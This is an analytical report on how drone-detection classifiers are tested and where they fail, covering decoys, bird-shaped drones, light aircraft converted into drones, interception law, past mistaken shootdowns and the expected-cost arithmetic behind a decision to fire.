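Testing on the same drone models as in training can also inflate the results. The classifier may have learned the rotor speed or body echo of those models, which will not help it identify an unfamiliar one. Testing at the same sites causes a similar problem, since a network can learn where the local road runs or how the gulls there fly. A stricter test uses drone models and sites that were left out of the training data entirely.

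Terrain and season change the number of objects and their behaviour. Moving a radar from the quietest of the six Gamekeeper sites to the busiest would produce 71% more false alarms even if the error rate stayed the same, and the error rate would probably change too.

*Unmanned aircraft systems* (2024), a test method from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), warns that leaves on trees can affect sensors and recommends testing in summer. But a summer test leaves out bare trees and the birds that arrive in other seasons. CEN also found that manufacturers' data sheets generally omit the weather during testing, although rain and fog affect most types of sensor.

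### The European COURAGEOUS method

Without a common test, buyers have had little basis for comparing products. Mohamoud, van de Pol and colleagues (2024), in *An Objective-Driven Test Method for Comparative Performance Evaluation of Commercial DTI Solutions*, write that performance claims for these systems "are currently not supported by evidence". Savage (2023) reported a similar concern at a trial in Belgium, where the organisers noted that several companies claimed their detectors detected 90% or 95% of drones.

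That trial was part of COURAGEOUS, an EU-funded project that ran from 2021 to 2024 and developed the method CEN published. The project held three field trials, in Greece in March 2023, Belgium in October 2023 and Spain in April 2024. The method has ten standard scenarios, all for civil security, such as an airport, a prison and a stadium. One of the trials used a maritime border, according to *Courageous test methods for counter UAS systems*. Armed forces could add their own scenarios.

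All systems in a trial are tested on the same flights. The organisers fly commercial and home-built drones on programmed routes, varying their height and speed. Police pilots also fly freely, and the companies do not know what to expect. A GPS logger on each drone records its true position, and each company's system records its results in a common file format. Analysts match each system's tracks to the true flight paths and calculate how well it detected, followed and identified the drones.

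Each measurement becomes a score from 0 to 1. Users can give more weight to the measures that matter most to them, so an airport and a prison can set different priorities. Software then combines the scores into a single score for detection, tracking or identification. This combined score can hide a serious weakness. With equal weights, a system that scores 0.9 for finding drones and 0.3 for avoiding false alarms gets the same combined score as one that scores 0.6 for both.

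The method also measures true and false positives by duration. Suppose a drone is in the area for 300 seconds and the system identifies it for 240 of them, but also labels a bird as a drone for 20 seconds. The system has identified the drone 80% of the time, and about 92% of its total "drone" time was correct. The result would be the same if the system had mislabeled ten birds for two seconds each, but the operator would have had ten false alarms to check instead of one.

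CEN's "false alarm rate" can also mislead a military buyer, because it is the share of alarms that are false, not the number of false alarms per hour. If a system raises ten false alarms and 20 real ones in a trial, its rate is 33%. If it raises ten false alarms at a base where only one real drone appears, its rate is 91%. A system therefore scores better on this measure in a trial with many drones than it would at a quiet base.

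The CEN method requires a falconer with at least one bird at the test site, but a falconer's bird may fly differently from a gull or a migrating flock. The organisers do not fit trackers to birds, so they may not be able to tell what caused a false alarm.

CEN has not yet set limits for several kinds of error. Under its document, a system for an international summit must detect every drone and should be immune to false alarms from birds, but the highest acceptable percentage of false positives is listed as "t.b.d." (to be determined). When the scores of birds and drones overlap, no threshold can guarantee both aims, so a buyer still has to decide how many missed drones and false alarms to accept.

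### How long a test must last

Showing that errors are rare takes a long test. If a system raises no false alarms during a test, the highest plausible false-alarm rate, at the usual 95% confidence level, is about three divided by the length of the test. A system would therefore have to run for three full days without a false alarm to support a claim of fewer than one a day. At 10,000 tracks an hour, that means about 720,000 harmless tracks, 13 times as many as Ahmad and colleagues had. The result would still apply only to the site and season of the test.

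Testing claims about detection also takes many flights. If one system detects 90% of drones and another 95%, a test with 25 flights for each will often fail to show the difference. Showing it reliably would take roughly 400 flights per system. A few days of trials are more likely to reveal large differences, such as one system missing most fixed-wing drones.

### Secret results and vendors' claims

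The COURAGEOUS trials produced performance data for individual systems, but the data aren't public. COURAGEOUS left all such figures out of its report on the trial in Spain because many companies had made this a condition of taking part. Some of the systems were still experimental, which helps to explain the companies' reluctance. *Standardized Evaluation of Counter-Drone Systems* concludes that the trials confirmed that the method can distinguish between systems, but it publishes no system scores, so readers can't check this.

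Company secrecy also limited the simulations. The project's engineers wanted to try the method on computer models of real products, but no manufacturer's model was available, so they built a simple generic one. This model can show whether the scoring works, but not how well any product performs.

Most public figures for products come from the vendors. The survey of 144 systems began with 260, and the researchers dropped the rest partly because the available information lacked detail. CEN describes the specifications it collected as "not fully reliable". Incident records add little, since only 5% of those for more than 200 drone incidents in Europe mention a working detection system.

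INTERPOL has completed the first trials of a follow-on testing programme for police and public safety agencies, according to Unmanned Airspace's *First trials of Interpol’s Project COURAGEOUS² C-UAS technology testing programme take place*. By 2025, the German standards body DIN and Britain's National Protective Security Authority were also working on test procedures for counter-drone systems, and the aviation standards group EUROCAE was developing requirements for airports.

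Armed forces often keep their test results secret. The live trials by Ahmad and colleagues are a partial exception. Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the work, and the researchers published false alarms per hour, but not for the proprietary software in the Gamekeeper product. Lithuania's trial of Sky Fortress could add newer military evidence if the published results include missed drones, false alarms and hours of operation.

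## Decoys, disguised drones and unfamiliar designs

Engineers test a classifier on targets they have already recorded, but in war the opponent chooses the next ones. An opponent who notices which drones get through can send more of them, whereas birds don't change how they fly in response to a classifier.

A change in the mix of targets is enough to lower a defender's results. From 22 to 28 November 2026, Russia launched just over 1,900 long-range drones at Ukraine, of which 1,126 were jet-powered Shaheds, according to UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*. Ukraine's General Staff said its forces stopped 77.4% of the jets and 91% of the other drones, or about 83% overall. If only a fifth of the drones had been jets, and the defenders had done equally well against each type, the overall rate would have been

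0.2 × 77.4% + 0.8 × 91% ≈ 88%

These interception figures come from one side, but a classifier's overall recognition rate also depends on the mix of drones. In August, propeller-driven Shaheds were still more common overall than jets, so a test set recorded that summer would contain too few jets to represent the week in November.

An opponent can make a harmless object look dangerous, which causes false positives, or make a dangerous one look harmless, which causes false negatives. A new design can cause either error if it doesn't match any type in the training data.

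### Decoy drones over Ukraine

Russia flies cheap decoys, such as the Gerbera and the Parody, among its armed Shaheds. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports that these decoys film from the air as well as draw fire. A classifier that labels a Gerbera a "drone" is correct, but a false positive occurs if the defender then treats an unarmed Gerbera as an armed drone.

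The best estimate is that decoys made up about 40% of launches in late 2025. It rests on the approximate numbers of strike drones that official sources began publishing that September, which Anokhin compiled:

| Month in 2025 | Drones launched | Strike drones | Decoys | Share of decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 5,298 | 3,063 | 2,235 | 42% |
| November | 5,447 | 3,355 | 2,092 | 38% |
| December | 5,131 | 3,065 | 2,066 | 40% |

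The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, calculated a decoy share of 38% for December, but it also used Ukrainian air force reports, so its figure is not an independent check. The share may have fallen since. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*, 4,335 of 6,583 drones in April 2026 were strike drones, which leaves 34% for decoys. Militarnyi's *OSINT* reports an open-source analyst's estimate of 30–40% for May.

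Estimates for early 2025 are much less reliable. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* estimated that only about a third of daily launches were Shahed-136s and called the number "extremely uncertain".

A defender can't apply the monthly share to a single night. On 5–6 December, 300 of 653 drones were strike drones, so decoys made up 54%. Anokhin found that strike drones could make up as much as 80% of small, targeted attacks, leaving 20% decoys.

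Decoys also make a defence look more successful than it is. Anokhin counted 886 hits in December, or 17% of all launches. If strike drones caused all the hits, 29% of the strike drones hit something.

Telling decoys from armed drones can save many interceptors for the armed ones. Suppose 500 drones approach, of which 200 are unarmed decoys, and the defender has 400 interceptors that never miss. If the defender can't tell the drones apart, 100 get through, about 60 of them armed. Now suppose a classifier recognises 70% of the decoys and mistakes 5% of the armed drones for decoys. The defender fires first at the 345 drones labelled as armed, then uses the remaining 55 interceptors on the others. Again 100 drones get through, but only about 10 of them are armed.

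| Decoys | Armed drones that get through without sorting | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All unarmed | 60 | about 10 |
| A quarter secretly armed | 70 | about 32 |

The second row matters because a drone labelled a "decoy" can still be dangerous. Some decoys carry small armour-piercing charges, according to Anokhin. *Enemy uses 60% Shaheds and 40% decoy drones in attacks* reports that Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian air force spokesman, also warned that Gerberas can carry explosives. The Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, says that Russian forces have used Gerberas with cameras and radio control to pursue moving targets. If defenders begin to ignore Gerberas, Russia has a reason to arm more of them.

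Russia has also tried to make armed drones look more dangerous to aircraft. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, as saying that some Shaheds carry mock-ups of the R-60 air-to-air missile to intimidate Ukrainian aircrews and draw the attention of interceptor units. The mock-ups are believable because observers spotted a Shahed with a real R-60 in late 2025. A sharper camera helps identify a mock-up only if it differs visibly from the real missile.

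### Drones that look like birds

In September 2026 a crow-shaped drone reportedly fooled detection systems during a US Air Force event at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The drone, the O1 from the US start-up Ornadyne, flies by flapping its wings, so it produces no rotor lines on a radar spectrogram, and its wingbeat may resemble a bird's.

Nieberg (2026), in *Drones built to look like birds evaded detection*, reported that Ornadyne's bird-like O1 drone "evaded sensor detection", but that claim comes from Ornadyne. Its chief executive said the drone "registered as a bird" in a release from the Defense Contract Management Agency, which sponsored the event. The Vanguard USA's *Ornadyne bird-like O1 drone fools sensors at Edwards* notes that the release names no sensors and quotes no government evaluator who confirms the result. An Air Force photo caption says the O1 can "spoof" a bird's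 flight profile to modern radars, but gives no measurements.

If the O1 registered as a bird, the sensors detected it but misclassified it. To judge how serious the error was, a reader would need to know the distances, the number of flights and how the same sensors labelled ordinary drones. A system that labelled every small object "bird" would have given the O1 the label its maker wanted, but it could not have identified any drone.

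Bird-like drones are an old idea. The War Zone's *The CIA’s Bird-Shaped Aquiline Drones Could Still Be Caged Up* describes Project Aquiline, an early CIA attempt at one. In 2013 the University of Maryland showed the Robo-Raven, a flapping drone for the US Army, and The Washington Times (2013) reported that hawks and eagles attacked it. According to The Vanguard USA, video of a Chinese exercise in 2024 showed commandos releasing a drone that resembled a tree sparrow.

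The disguise limits what the drone can carry. The O1 weighs one pound (0.45 kg) and can carry a small payload such as a camera, so it is mainly a reconnaissance threat, although its pictures could help direct other weapons. A much heavier attack drone can't pass for a crow, but a light aircraft converted into a drone can still pass for an ordinary one.

Bird-shaped drones also make it riskier to dismiss every bird. Suppose 6,000 of a site's tracks each hour are birds, and an operator needs ten seconds to check one with a camera. Checking one bird in twenty would take 50 minutes of every hour. If the operator picked the birds at random, a disguised drone that formed a single track would go unchecked 19 times out of 20.

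### New designs and "unknown" labels

Some drones are hard to classify even when they aren't disguised. The Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* asks in a headline whether Russia's new Geran-5 is a cruise missile or a loitering munition, an attack drone that can circle while it searches for a target. A neural network with no category for such a design may still assign it to one of its existing categories with high confidence.

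If a network is trained to recognise birds, propeller drones and light aircraft, and the light aircraft in its training data were faster than the drones, higher speed may raise its score for "light aircraft". A jet-powered drone flies faster than either, which may raise that score further. If the raw outputs are 6 for light aircraft, 1 for drone and 0 for bird, softmax turns them into a score of about 0.99 for light aircraft.

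The simplest defence is to let the software answer "unknown" when its highest score is too low. The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Withholding a label is worthwhile when

chance of a wrong label × cost of a wrong label > cost of a further check

If a wrong label is 100 times as bad as a camera check, the software should withhold any label with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. This requires calibrated scores. If 3% of 10,000 tracks an hour scored below 0.99, one operator would spend 50 minutes of every hour on the checks. The jet-powered drone, which scored just over 0.99, would still be labeled "light aircraft".

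Engineers can catch some of these confident mistakes by measuring how far an object lies from the training examples. For a single feature such as speed, the distance is

d = |speed of the object − average speed of that kind| / typical spread

Suppose the light aircraft in the training data averaged 60 metres per second with a spread of 10, and the propeller drones averaged 50 with a spread of 5. A jet drone at 120 metres per second is 6 spreads from the light aircraft average and 14 from the propeller drone average, so a test that flags anything more than 3 spreads from every known class would mark it as unfamiliar. Fuller versions of this test combine many features, often the numbers that the network computes just before its scores.

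This check also flags harmless objects that are unusual. If it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless tracks an hour, operators would receive 2,400 false alerts a day, and any alert for a new drone would be mixed in with them. After a unit moves its radar to a new base, many local birds may look unfamiliar. Raising the limit reduces the alerts but lets through new designs that differ only slightly from old ones.

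The check is also weak against a good disguise, because the more closely a crow-shaped drone resembles the examples of real crows, the less unfamiliar it looks. An unfamiliar object may also be a balloon or a home-built aircraft, so the flag is a reason to gather more evidence, not proof of a threat.

### Sensors that a disguise must fool together

A disguise that works on one sensor may fail on another. A crow-shaped drone that sends live video to its pilot transmits a radio signal, which a real crow does not. If the drone only records the video, a radio receiver can't help. A microphone may not help either, because Ornadyne says that flapping wings make the O1 much quieter than propellers would.

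Tests on ordinary drones can overstate the protection gained by combining sensors. Suppose a radar and a camera each miss 10% of ordinary drones and their errors are independent, so both miss the same drone only 1% of the time. An opponent then builds a drone that the radar misses 80% of the time and the camera 70%. Even if the errors remain independent, both sensors miss it 56% of the time. The camera still cuts misses from 80% to 56%, but tests on ordinary drones would have led the defender to expect 1%.

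Changes that help a drone evade defenders can also make it easier to detect. Anokhin reports that a growing share of Shaheds carry live video cameras and radio modems, which let operators adjust the route and evade defenders. A classifier designed to recognize straight, programmed flights may do worse against these drones, but receivers can detect the radio signals they emit.

More sensors also mean more equipment to buy, align and connect. In October 2026 the US Army tested a small ground robot in Morocco that can set out six small sensors, according to UA.News' *US Army tests drone-detection robots in Morocco*. Spreading out sensors this way gives operators several sources of evidence, but the Army still has to join many such devices into one network and process all their data.

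### Retraining and obsolete test results

When a new drone appears, engineers can record it, confirm what it was and add the recordings to the training data. They then retrain the classifier and send the update to units in the field. Retraining can work quickly when the change is small, as Sky Fortress's developers said it did after Russia changed the Shahed's sound. But the first useful recordings of a new design may come from successful attacks.

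Practice targets can supply some examples earlier. Roaten reports in *Pentagon's C-UAS organization testing new red-air UAS* that Joint Interagency Task Force 401 wants a wider variety of target drones because variety improves its test results. The organisers of the Edwards trials want to collect performance data and user feedback in a common knowledge base, according to DVIDS's *'Game of Drones’ highlights Edwards Air Force Base*. But target drones can only imitate designs the defender knows about or has guessed.

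Early recordings are also scarce, and engineers have to divide them between training and testing. Suppose they have 20 flights of a new jet drone, train on 15 and keep five for testing. Even if the classifier recognises all five, its true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 45%. Keeping more flights for testing would reduce that uncertainty but leave fewer for training.

Wrong labels can make retraining harmful. If software labels a crow-shaped drone "bird" and automatically adds the recording to its training examples of birds, the next version will be more likely to repeat the mistake. Having people confirm the labels reduces this risk but slows the update and takes experts away from other work.

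Retraining can also change how the network classifies old targets. A version that has learned to recognise jet drones may recognise fewer quadcopters, or raise more false alarms from gulls, so the earlier error rates no longer apply to it. Engineers can replay old recordings through the new version within hours and catch many of these problems, provided they kept those recordings out of the training data. These tests can't show how the new version performs in conditions that nobody recorded.

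New field tests take much longer. If the developers release an update every week, the three-day run needed to support a claim of fewer than one false alarm a day takes up almost half the time between updates. To support a claim that the system misses fewer than 10% of a drone model's flights, they would also need about 30 flights of that model without a miss. For ten models, that means 300 flights per update.

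Commanders must therefore choose between an older version of the software with known error rates on older drones and a newer one with less test evidence. They can limit the risk by first running both versions side by side and comparing their labels, without letting the new version trigger alarms or weapons. This uses extra computing power and delays protection against the new drone.

Slow purchasing adds to the delay. The British Army plans to issue new drone detectors to soldiers and fit them to vehicles by April 2027, under an investment announced on 17 November 2026. Shephard Media's *Armed forces race to keep counter-UAS defences up to date* warns that the drones may have changed by then.

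## Light aircraft that may have people on board

A light aircraft is a small aeroplane, usually with a propeller and one to six seats. Its radar echo, speed and altitude overlap with those of large drones. Shooting one down by mistake can kill a pilot and passengers.

### Overlap with large drones

The approximate figures below compare two attack drones with two light aircraft.

| Aircraft | Wingspan | Maximum take-off weight | Speed |
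|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-136 | 2.5 m | 200 kg | 185 km/h |
| Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish military drone | 12 m | 700 kg | 130 km/h |
| Aeroprakt A-22, a Ukrainian two-seater | 10 m | 450–600 kg | up to 220 km/h |
| Cessna 172, an American four-seater | 11 m | 1,100 kg | 225 km/h |

A Shahed and a Cessna fly at similar speeds, but a camera can tell them apart by size and shape at close range. The TB2 drone is harder to distinguish from a light aircraft at a distance. Radar textbooks give a small single-engine aeroplane a radar cross-section of about 1 square metre, but this can change more than tenfold with the viewing angle, so a large drone can easily produce a similar echo. Sound may not distinguish them either, because many TB2s and A-22 light aircraft have engines from the same Rotax family.

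A sharp enough image would still show the difference, since the TB2 has an unusual tail and no cockpit. Until 2024, a defender who recognised an ordinary light aircraft could reasonably assume that someone was on board.

### Light aircraft converted into attack drones

On 2 April 2024, a light aircraft without a pilot flew into a building at Yelabuga in Tatarstan, where Russia makes Shahed drones. The target was 1,265 km from Ukraine. The War Zone's *Russia's Shahed-136 Factory Attacked By Light Plane Converted Into A Drone* describes video of the aircraft coming in low and exploding. It looked like an A-22, which Kyiv Post describes as a civilian aeroplane used widely around the world.

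Such a conversion needs little new technology. A developer quoted by DroneXL (2024) said that connecting a smaller drone's autopilot and navigation system to a piloted plane was "not a very hard task". The A-22 version carries 200 kg of explosives, according to unnamed sources of the German newspaper Bild cited in Charter 97's *Ukrainian Engineers Turn Light Aircraft Into UAV Capable Of Reaching Moscow* (2024). Aeroprakt has built more than a thousand A-22s since 1996.

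Ukraine has kept using pilotless light aircraft. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga April 2025 Post Attack Analysis and Defensive Site Identification* identifies a similar aircraft in an attack on the same industrial zone a year later. Trench Art's *Ukraine's 'High Speed' Pilotless Bombers Are Lobbing 550-Pound Bombs* describes pilotless A-22s that drop a bomb weighing about 250 kg and fly home. It gives their range as 1,200 miles (1,900 km), but the strikes on Tatarstan support only the lower figure of 1,200 km given by Bild.

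A classifier that labels such an aircraft "A-22" is correct, but the label no longer shows whether anyone is inside. Training it on more pictures of A-22s can't solve this, because the converted aircraft and the private one have nearly the same shape, engine and propeller.

### What sensors can show about occupancy

A camera can sometimes show a person in the cockpit, but only at short range. The camera in the earlier example has 640 pixels across a 5.5-degree view, so a pilot's head about 15 cm wide spans one pixel at 1 km. It spans ten pixels at 100 metres, which an A-22 at full speed covers in less than two seconds. A lens ten times as long would give ten pixels at 1 km, but with a much narrower view. Reflections on the windows, shade or darkness can also hide the pilot.

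A thermal camera may not show whether anyone is on board, even at night. Ordinary window glass and clear plastic block most of the long-wave infrared light that these cameras record, so the picture shows the temperature of the window instead of the person behind it.

Seeing a person move in the cockpit is strong evidence that the aircraft is occupied, though an attacker could put a dummy in the seat. An apparently empty cockpit is weaker evidence that the aircraft is a drone, because passengers may be out of view. Signs that the aircraft has been converted into a drone, such as a bomb under the fuselage or an extra aerial, are more useful if the camera can see them clearly.

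Radar measures the aircraft's movement and the turning of its propeller, which are much the same with or without a pilot. A radio receiver may pick up a video link, which suggests remote control, but the absence of a link is only weak evidence that a pilot is on board. A transponder signal identifies the aircraft but doesn't show whether anyone is inside. A voice reply on the radio suggests a pilot on board, although an operator on the ground could be speaking through a relay.

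Silence on the radio is easy to misread. Suppose 100 crewed light aircraft stray from their planned routes near a peaceful border for every converted attack drone there. If 30 of the crewed aircraft fail to answer a radio call, and the drone fails too, 30 of the 31 silent aircraft have people on board. In a war zone closed to civil flights, there might be 100 drones for every crewed aircraft, and nearly every silent aircraft would be a drone. Silence can therefore justify opposite conclusions in peace and war, and a pilot who strays into a war zone is likely to be mistaken for an attacker.

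### Article 3 bis and interception

The main international rule was adopted after another mistaken shooting. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. In May 1984, members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, adopted the rule as Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation. The article came into force in 1998.

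Under Article 3 bis, every state "must refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight". A state that intercepts a civil aircraft must not endanger the people on board. The state may order the aircraft to land if the aircraft is flying over its territory without permission, or if the state has reasonable grounds to conclude that someone is using the aircraft for a purpose contrary to the convention. The aircraft must obey, but disobedience does not by itself permit the state to shoot.

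The protection has limits. Article 3 bis does not change states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defence against an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far this covers a hijacked airliner. The convention also excludes aircraft in military, customs or police service, so an A-22 that an air force flies as a bomber is a military aircraft, even if it was built for private owners. In wartime, Article 89 preserves belligerents' freedom of action, although the laws of war still forbid deliberate attacks on civilians.

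Whether it is lawful to shoot down an aircraft can depend on who is on board. In 2006 Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners. The court held that killing innocent passengers to save others would violate their human dignity. That objection did not apply to a pilotless aircraft or one carrying only attackers.

Before anyone considers weapons, the usual procedure is to establish who is flying the aircraft and to guide it away or make it land:

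1. Air-defence staff ask civil controllers whether the track matches a flight plan or a known aircraft.
2. Controllers call the pilot, including on the emergency frequency, 121.5 megahertz.
3. A fighter or helicopter approaches from behind, and its crew read the registration number and look for signs of distress.
4. The interceptor takes a position slightly ahead, normally on the left, where the other pilot can see it. It rocks its wings and turns slowly to signal "follow me".
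5. The intercepted pilot rocks the aircraft's wings in reply and follows.

ICAO treats interception of civil aircraft as a last resort because it is dangerous. The two aircraft may collide, and a frightened pilot may turn the wrong way. A fighter can't fly as slowly as many light aircraft, so it has to circle and pass repeatedly, and its pilot has only a few seconds to look on each pass.

### The time an interception needs

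An A-22 flying at 220 km/h arrives 98 seconds after a radar first detects it 6 km away. Checking flight plans and making two radio calls could use up most of that time. The next table shows how far the aircraft would fly before an interceptor finished a two-minute visual inspection.

| Interceptor | Time needed | Distance the A-22 flies |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter that takes off after 10 minutes and flies 50 km | 15 min 20 s | 56 km |
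| Fighter already on patrol 50 km away | 5 min 20 s | 20 km |
| Helicopter already in the air 5 km away | 3 min 12 s | 12 km |

The fighters fly at 900 km/h and the helicopter at 250 km/h. A radar on a 10-metre mast can detect an aircraft 56 km away only if the aircraft is more than about 110 metres above flat ground. Defenders who can detect objects only a few kilometres away would therefore have to decide without a visual inspection, unless a more distant radar or an aircraft on patrol gave them earlier warning.

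Warning lights can save more of this time than faster classification, which would save only a few seconds. Around Washington, the US and Canadian air-defence command, NORAD, points red and green lasers from the ground at straying aircraft, and a pilot can see them at once. If the aircraft turns away, that suggests someone noticed the lights, but that person could be in the cockpit or watching through a camera.

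### Mathias Rust's flight to Moscow, 1987

On 28 May 1987 Mathias Rust, an 18-year-old West German, flew a rented Cessna 172 from Helsinki to Moscow and landed beside Red Square. Soviet radars had detected the plane near the Estonian coast, and it gave no IFF reply. A fighter pilot sent to look reported a white sports plane but did not receive permission to attack.

Tom LeCompte's 2005 account in the Smithsonian's *Air & Space* magazine describes how the Cessna's label then changed along its route. Near Pskov, an officer had all the aircraft in the area marked as friendly because trainee pilots there often forgot to switch their IFF codes. Further east, controllers mistook the Cessna for a helicopter helping at the site of an air crash.

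The fighter pilot had correctly recognised the kind of aircraft, but one air-defence district then failed to pass the sighting reliably to the next, and staff relied on an assumption when there was no IFF reply. Orders issued after flight 007 also allowed only the highest commanders to decide whether to fire at civil aircraft. The commanders' caution saved Rust's life, but an armed Cessna would have got through in the same way. Mikhail Gorbachev dismissed his defence minister and the head of the air-defence forces.

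### The missionary aircraft over Peru, 2001

Crews in Peru shot at the wrong aircraft even though they had time to inspect it. From 1995 the United States helped the Peruvian air force find planes suspected of smuggling drugs. On 20 April 2001 a surveillance jet operated for the CIA detected a single-engine Cessna floatplane near the Brazilian border. The jet's American crew and the Peruvian officer on board found no flight plan for the Cessna, and the officer treated it as a suspected smuggler.

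The plane belonged to a Baptist missionary group. A Peruvian fighter opened fire and killed Veronica Bowers and her infant daughter, Charity. The wounded pilot landed on the Amazon, and he, Bowers's husband and her son survived.

The US Senate intelligence committee's October 2001 review found that the crews had cut short or skipped the required steps. The Americans had said they doubted the plane was a smuggler's, but they and the Peruvians struggled to understand each other's language. Nobody looked up the plane's owner by its registration number before the fighter fired. The radio warnings went out on frequencies the missionary pilot was not using, while he spoke to the Iquitos control tower on another.

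Everyone involved knew they were following a light aircraft with people inside. An automatic check of the registration number might have prevented the deaths, whereas a better image classifier would only have confirmed what they already knew. In 2008 the CIA's inspector general reported that crews in earlier shootdowns had also routinely disregarded the procedures, sometimes firing within two or three minutes of sighting a plane.

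### The gyrocopter at the US Capitol, 2015

Douglas Hughes, a postal worker from Florida, landed a gyrocopter on the lawn of the US Capitol on 15 April 2015. A gyrocopter is a very small aircraft with a propeller and an unpowered rotor on top. Hughes had flown about 110 km from Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, through some of the most closely guarded airspace in the United States, to deliver letters about campaign finance to Congress.

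Michael Huerta, then head of the Federal Aviation Administration, told a House committee two weeks later that the gyrocopter had appeared only intermittently on radar. Analysts later found its slow track in the unfiltered data, but controllers' displays filter out most such returns as clutter. Admiral William Gortney, then commander of NORAD, similarly said that the gyrocopter's speed, height and radar cross-section fell below the thresholds for distinguishing aircraft from other objects.

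The radar had therefore received the echo, but no operator recognised it as an aircraft, so interception could not begin. Lower thresholds might have revealed the gyrocopter but also produced many more false tracks. Human warnings did not lead to an interception either. The Secret Service had interviewed Hughes about his plans in 2013, and the Tampa Bay Times, which knew of the flight, contacted the authorities shortly before he landed.

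### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 2020

Even large passenger aircraft are at risk. Danish soldiers have fired shots near one, and air defences have brought down two airliners since 2020.

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran was expecting an American attack after firing missiles at US forces in Iraq. Its military had ordered civil controllers to get military clearance for each departure. AIN (2020) reports that the air-defence coordination centre cleared Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, a Boeing 737, to leave Tehran. About five minutes after take-off, two missiles destroyed the aircraft, killing all 176 people on board.

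The missiles came from a Tor-M1, a mobile short-range system that NATO calls the SA-15. Its crew had failed to realign it with north after moving it, so every bearing was wrong by 107 degrees according to Iran's report of July 2020, or 105 degrees in later accounts. The error made an ordinary departure look like an attack because, as Janes explains, the crew believed the airliner was approaching from the southwest when it had come from the airport to the southeast.

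The crew tried to report the target within 30 seconds of detecting it, but the coordination centre never received the message. Staff there had cleared the flight four minutes earlier and might have noticed the mistake. The operator fired even though, according to the Iranian report quoted by OPSGROUP, an operator who can't reach the centre and has no order to fire must hold fire.

The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) agrees that the operator probably misidentified the airliner, but places more blame on his commanders. A misalignment of that size should have been obvious to them, especially since the unit had probably contacted them about earlier departures. Experts consulted for the report also thought the operator might have been so focused on threats from one direction that he missed signs of a commercial flight. The published findings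 do not attribute the error to machine learning. A simple comparison of the radar's tracks with known departures could have exposed the misalignment before the flight took off.

Countries still dispute whether Iran broke the convention. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain brought a claim to the ICAO Council in January 2024, accusing Iran of using weapons against a civil aircraft in flight. The council decided on 17 March 2025 that it could hear the case, and Iran appealed a month later, according to the International Court of Justice (2025). Iran told the court that its forces had acted "unintentionally and due to human error" and without authorisation, CTV News reports. The four countries filed their written response on 27 March 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2026). The appeal concerns only the council's jurisdiction, so the court will not decide whether Iran violated Article 3 bis.

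### Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243, 2024

The sequence of errors is much less clear for Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243, an Embraer 190 flying from Baku to Grozny in southern Russia on 25 December 2024. The aircraft was damaged near Grozny, crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. The crash killed 38 people and 29 survived, according to Report's *Kazakhstan continues probe into AZAL crash near Aktau* (2026).

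In October 2025 Vladimir Putin told Azerbaijan's president that Russia had been tracking three Ukrainian drones that night and that its air-defence system had malfunctioned. He said two missiles had exploded perhaps ten metres from the aircraft, possibly by self-destructing, and attributed the damage mainly to missile fragments rather than the warheads (Kremlin, *Meeting with President of Azerbaijan Ilham Aliyev*, 2025).

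Kazakhstan's investigators gave a different view of the damage in their interim statement of December 2025. They said that warhead elements presumably caused it but that they could not establish where the warhead came from, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. The same month, Russia's Investigative Committee closed its criminal case without holding anyone accountable, according to The Insider.

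On 15 April 2026 the two governments announced a settlement that included compensation. The *Joint Statement* (Azerbaijan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) attributes the crash to the "unintended operation" of an air-defence system in Russian airspace. That phrase could describe a crew that mistook the airliner for a drone, a missile that missed a drone and homed in on the airliner, or an accidental launch. Neither the settlement nor Putin's account explains how the crew or their software labelled the aircraft, so it isn't established that anyone misclassified it. But Russia had left the route open to passenger flights while its air defences were tracking drones. Kazakhstan's investigation was still open in May 2026, and the country's transport ministry has promised that the final report will cover the causes and recommend safety measures.

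## Deciding whether to fire: thresholds, time and the human operator

A commander may be right to shoot at one object and not at another with the same classifier score. The decision also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do, how much time is left and who has the authority to fire.

### The firing threshold

Let p be the probability that an object is a threat, C_F the cost of hitting a harmless object and C_M the cost of letting a threat through. If the defender fires, the object is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. If the defender holds fire, the expected cost is p × C_M. Firing costs less when

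p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F

which rearranges to

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so any unit will do. Suppose the object is too small to carry a person, and an attack drone would hit a fuel depot. If the harm from shooting down a stray hobby drone is 1 and the harm from letting an attack drone through is 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. Now suppose the object could be a light aircraft with people on board, while an attack drone would only damage an empty shed. If the harm from shooting down the aircraft is 50 and the harm from letting the drone through is 1, the threshold is 50/51, or about 0.98.

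The unknown object near the air base scored 0.85 for drone. During an attack in which half of all similar tracks are drones, that score could correspond to an 85% probability of a drone. If 60% of the drones in the area are hostile, the probability of a threat is 0.85 × 0.6, or 0.51. The defender should fire in the first case and hold fire in the second. On a quiet day, when drones are rare, the same score leaves the probability of a threat so low that the defender should hold fire in both cases.

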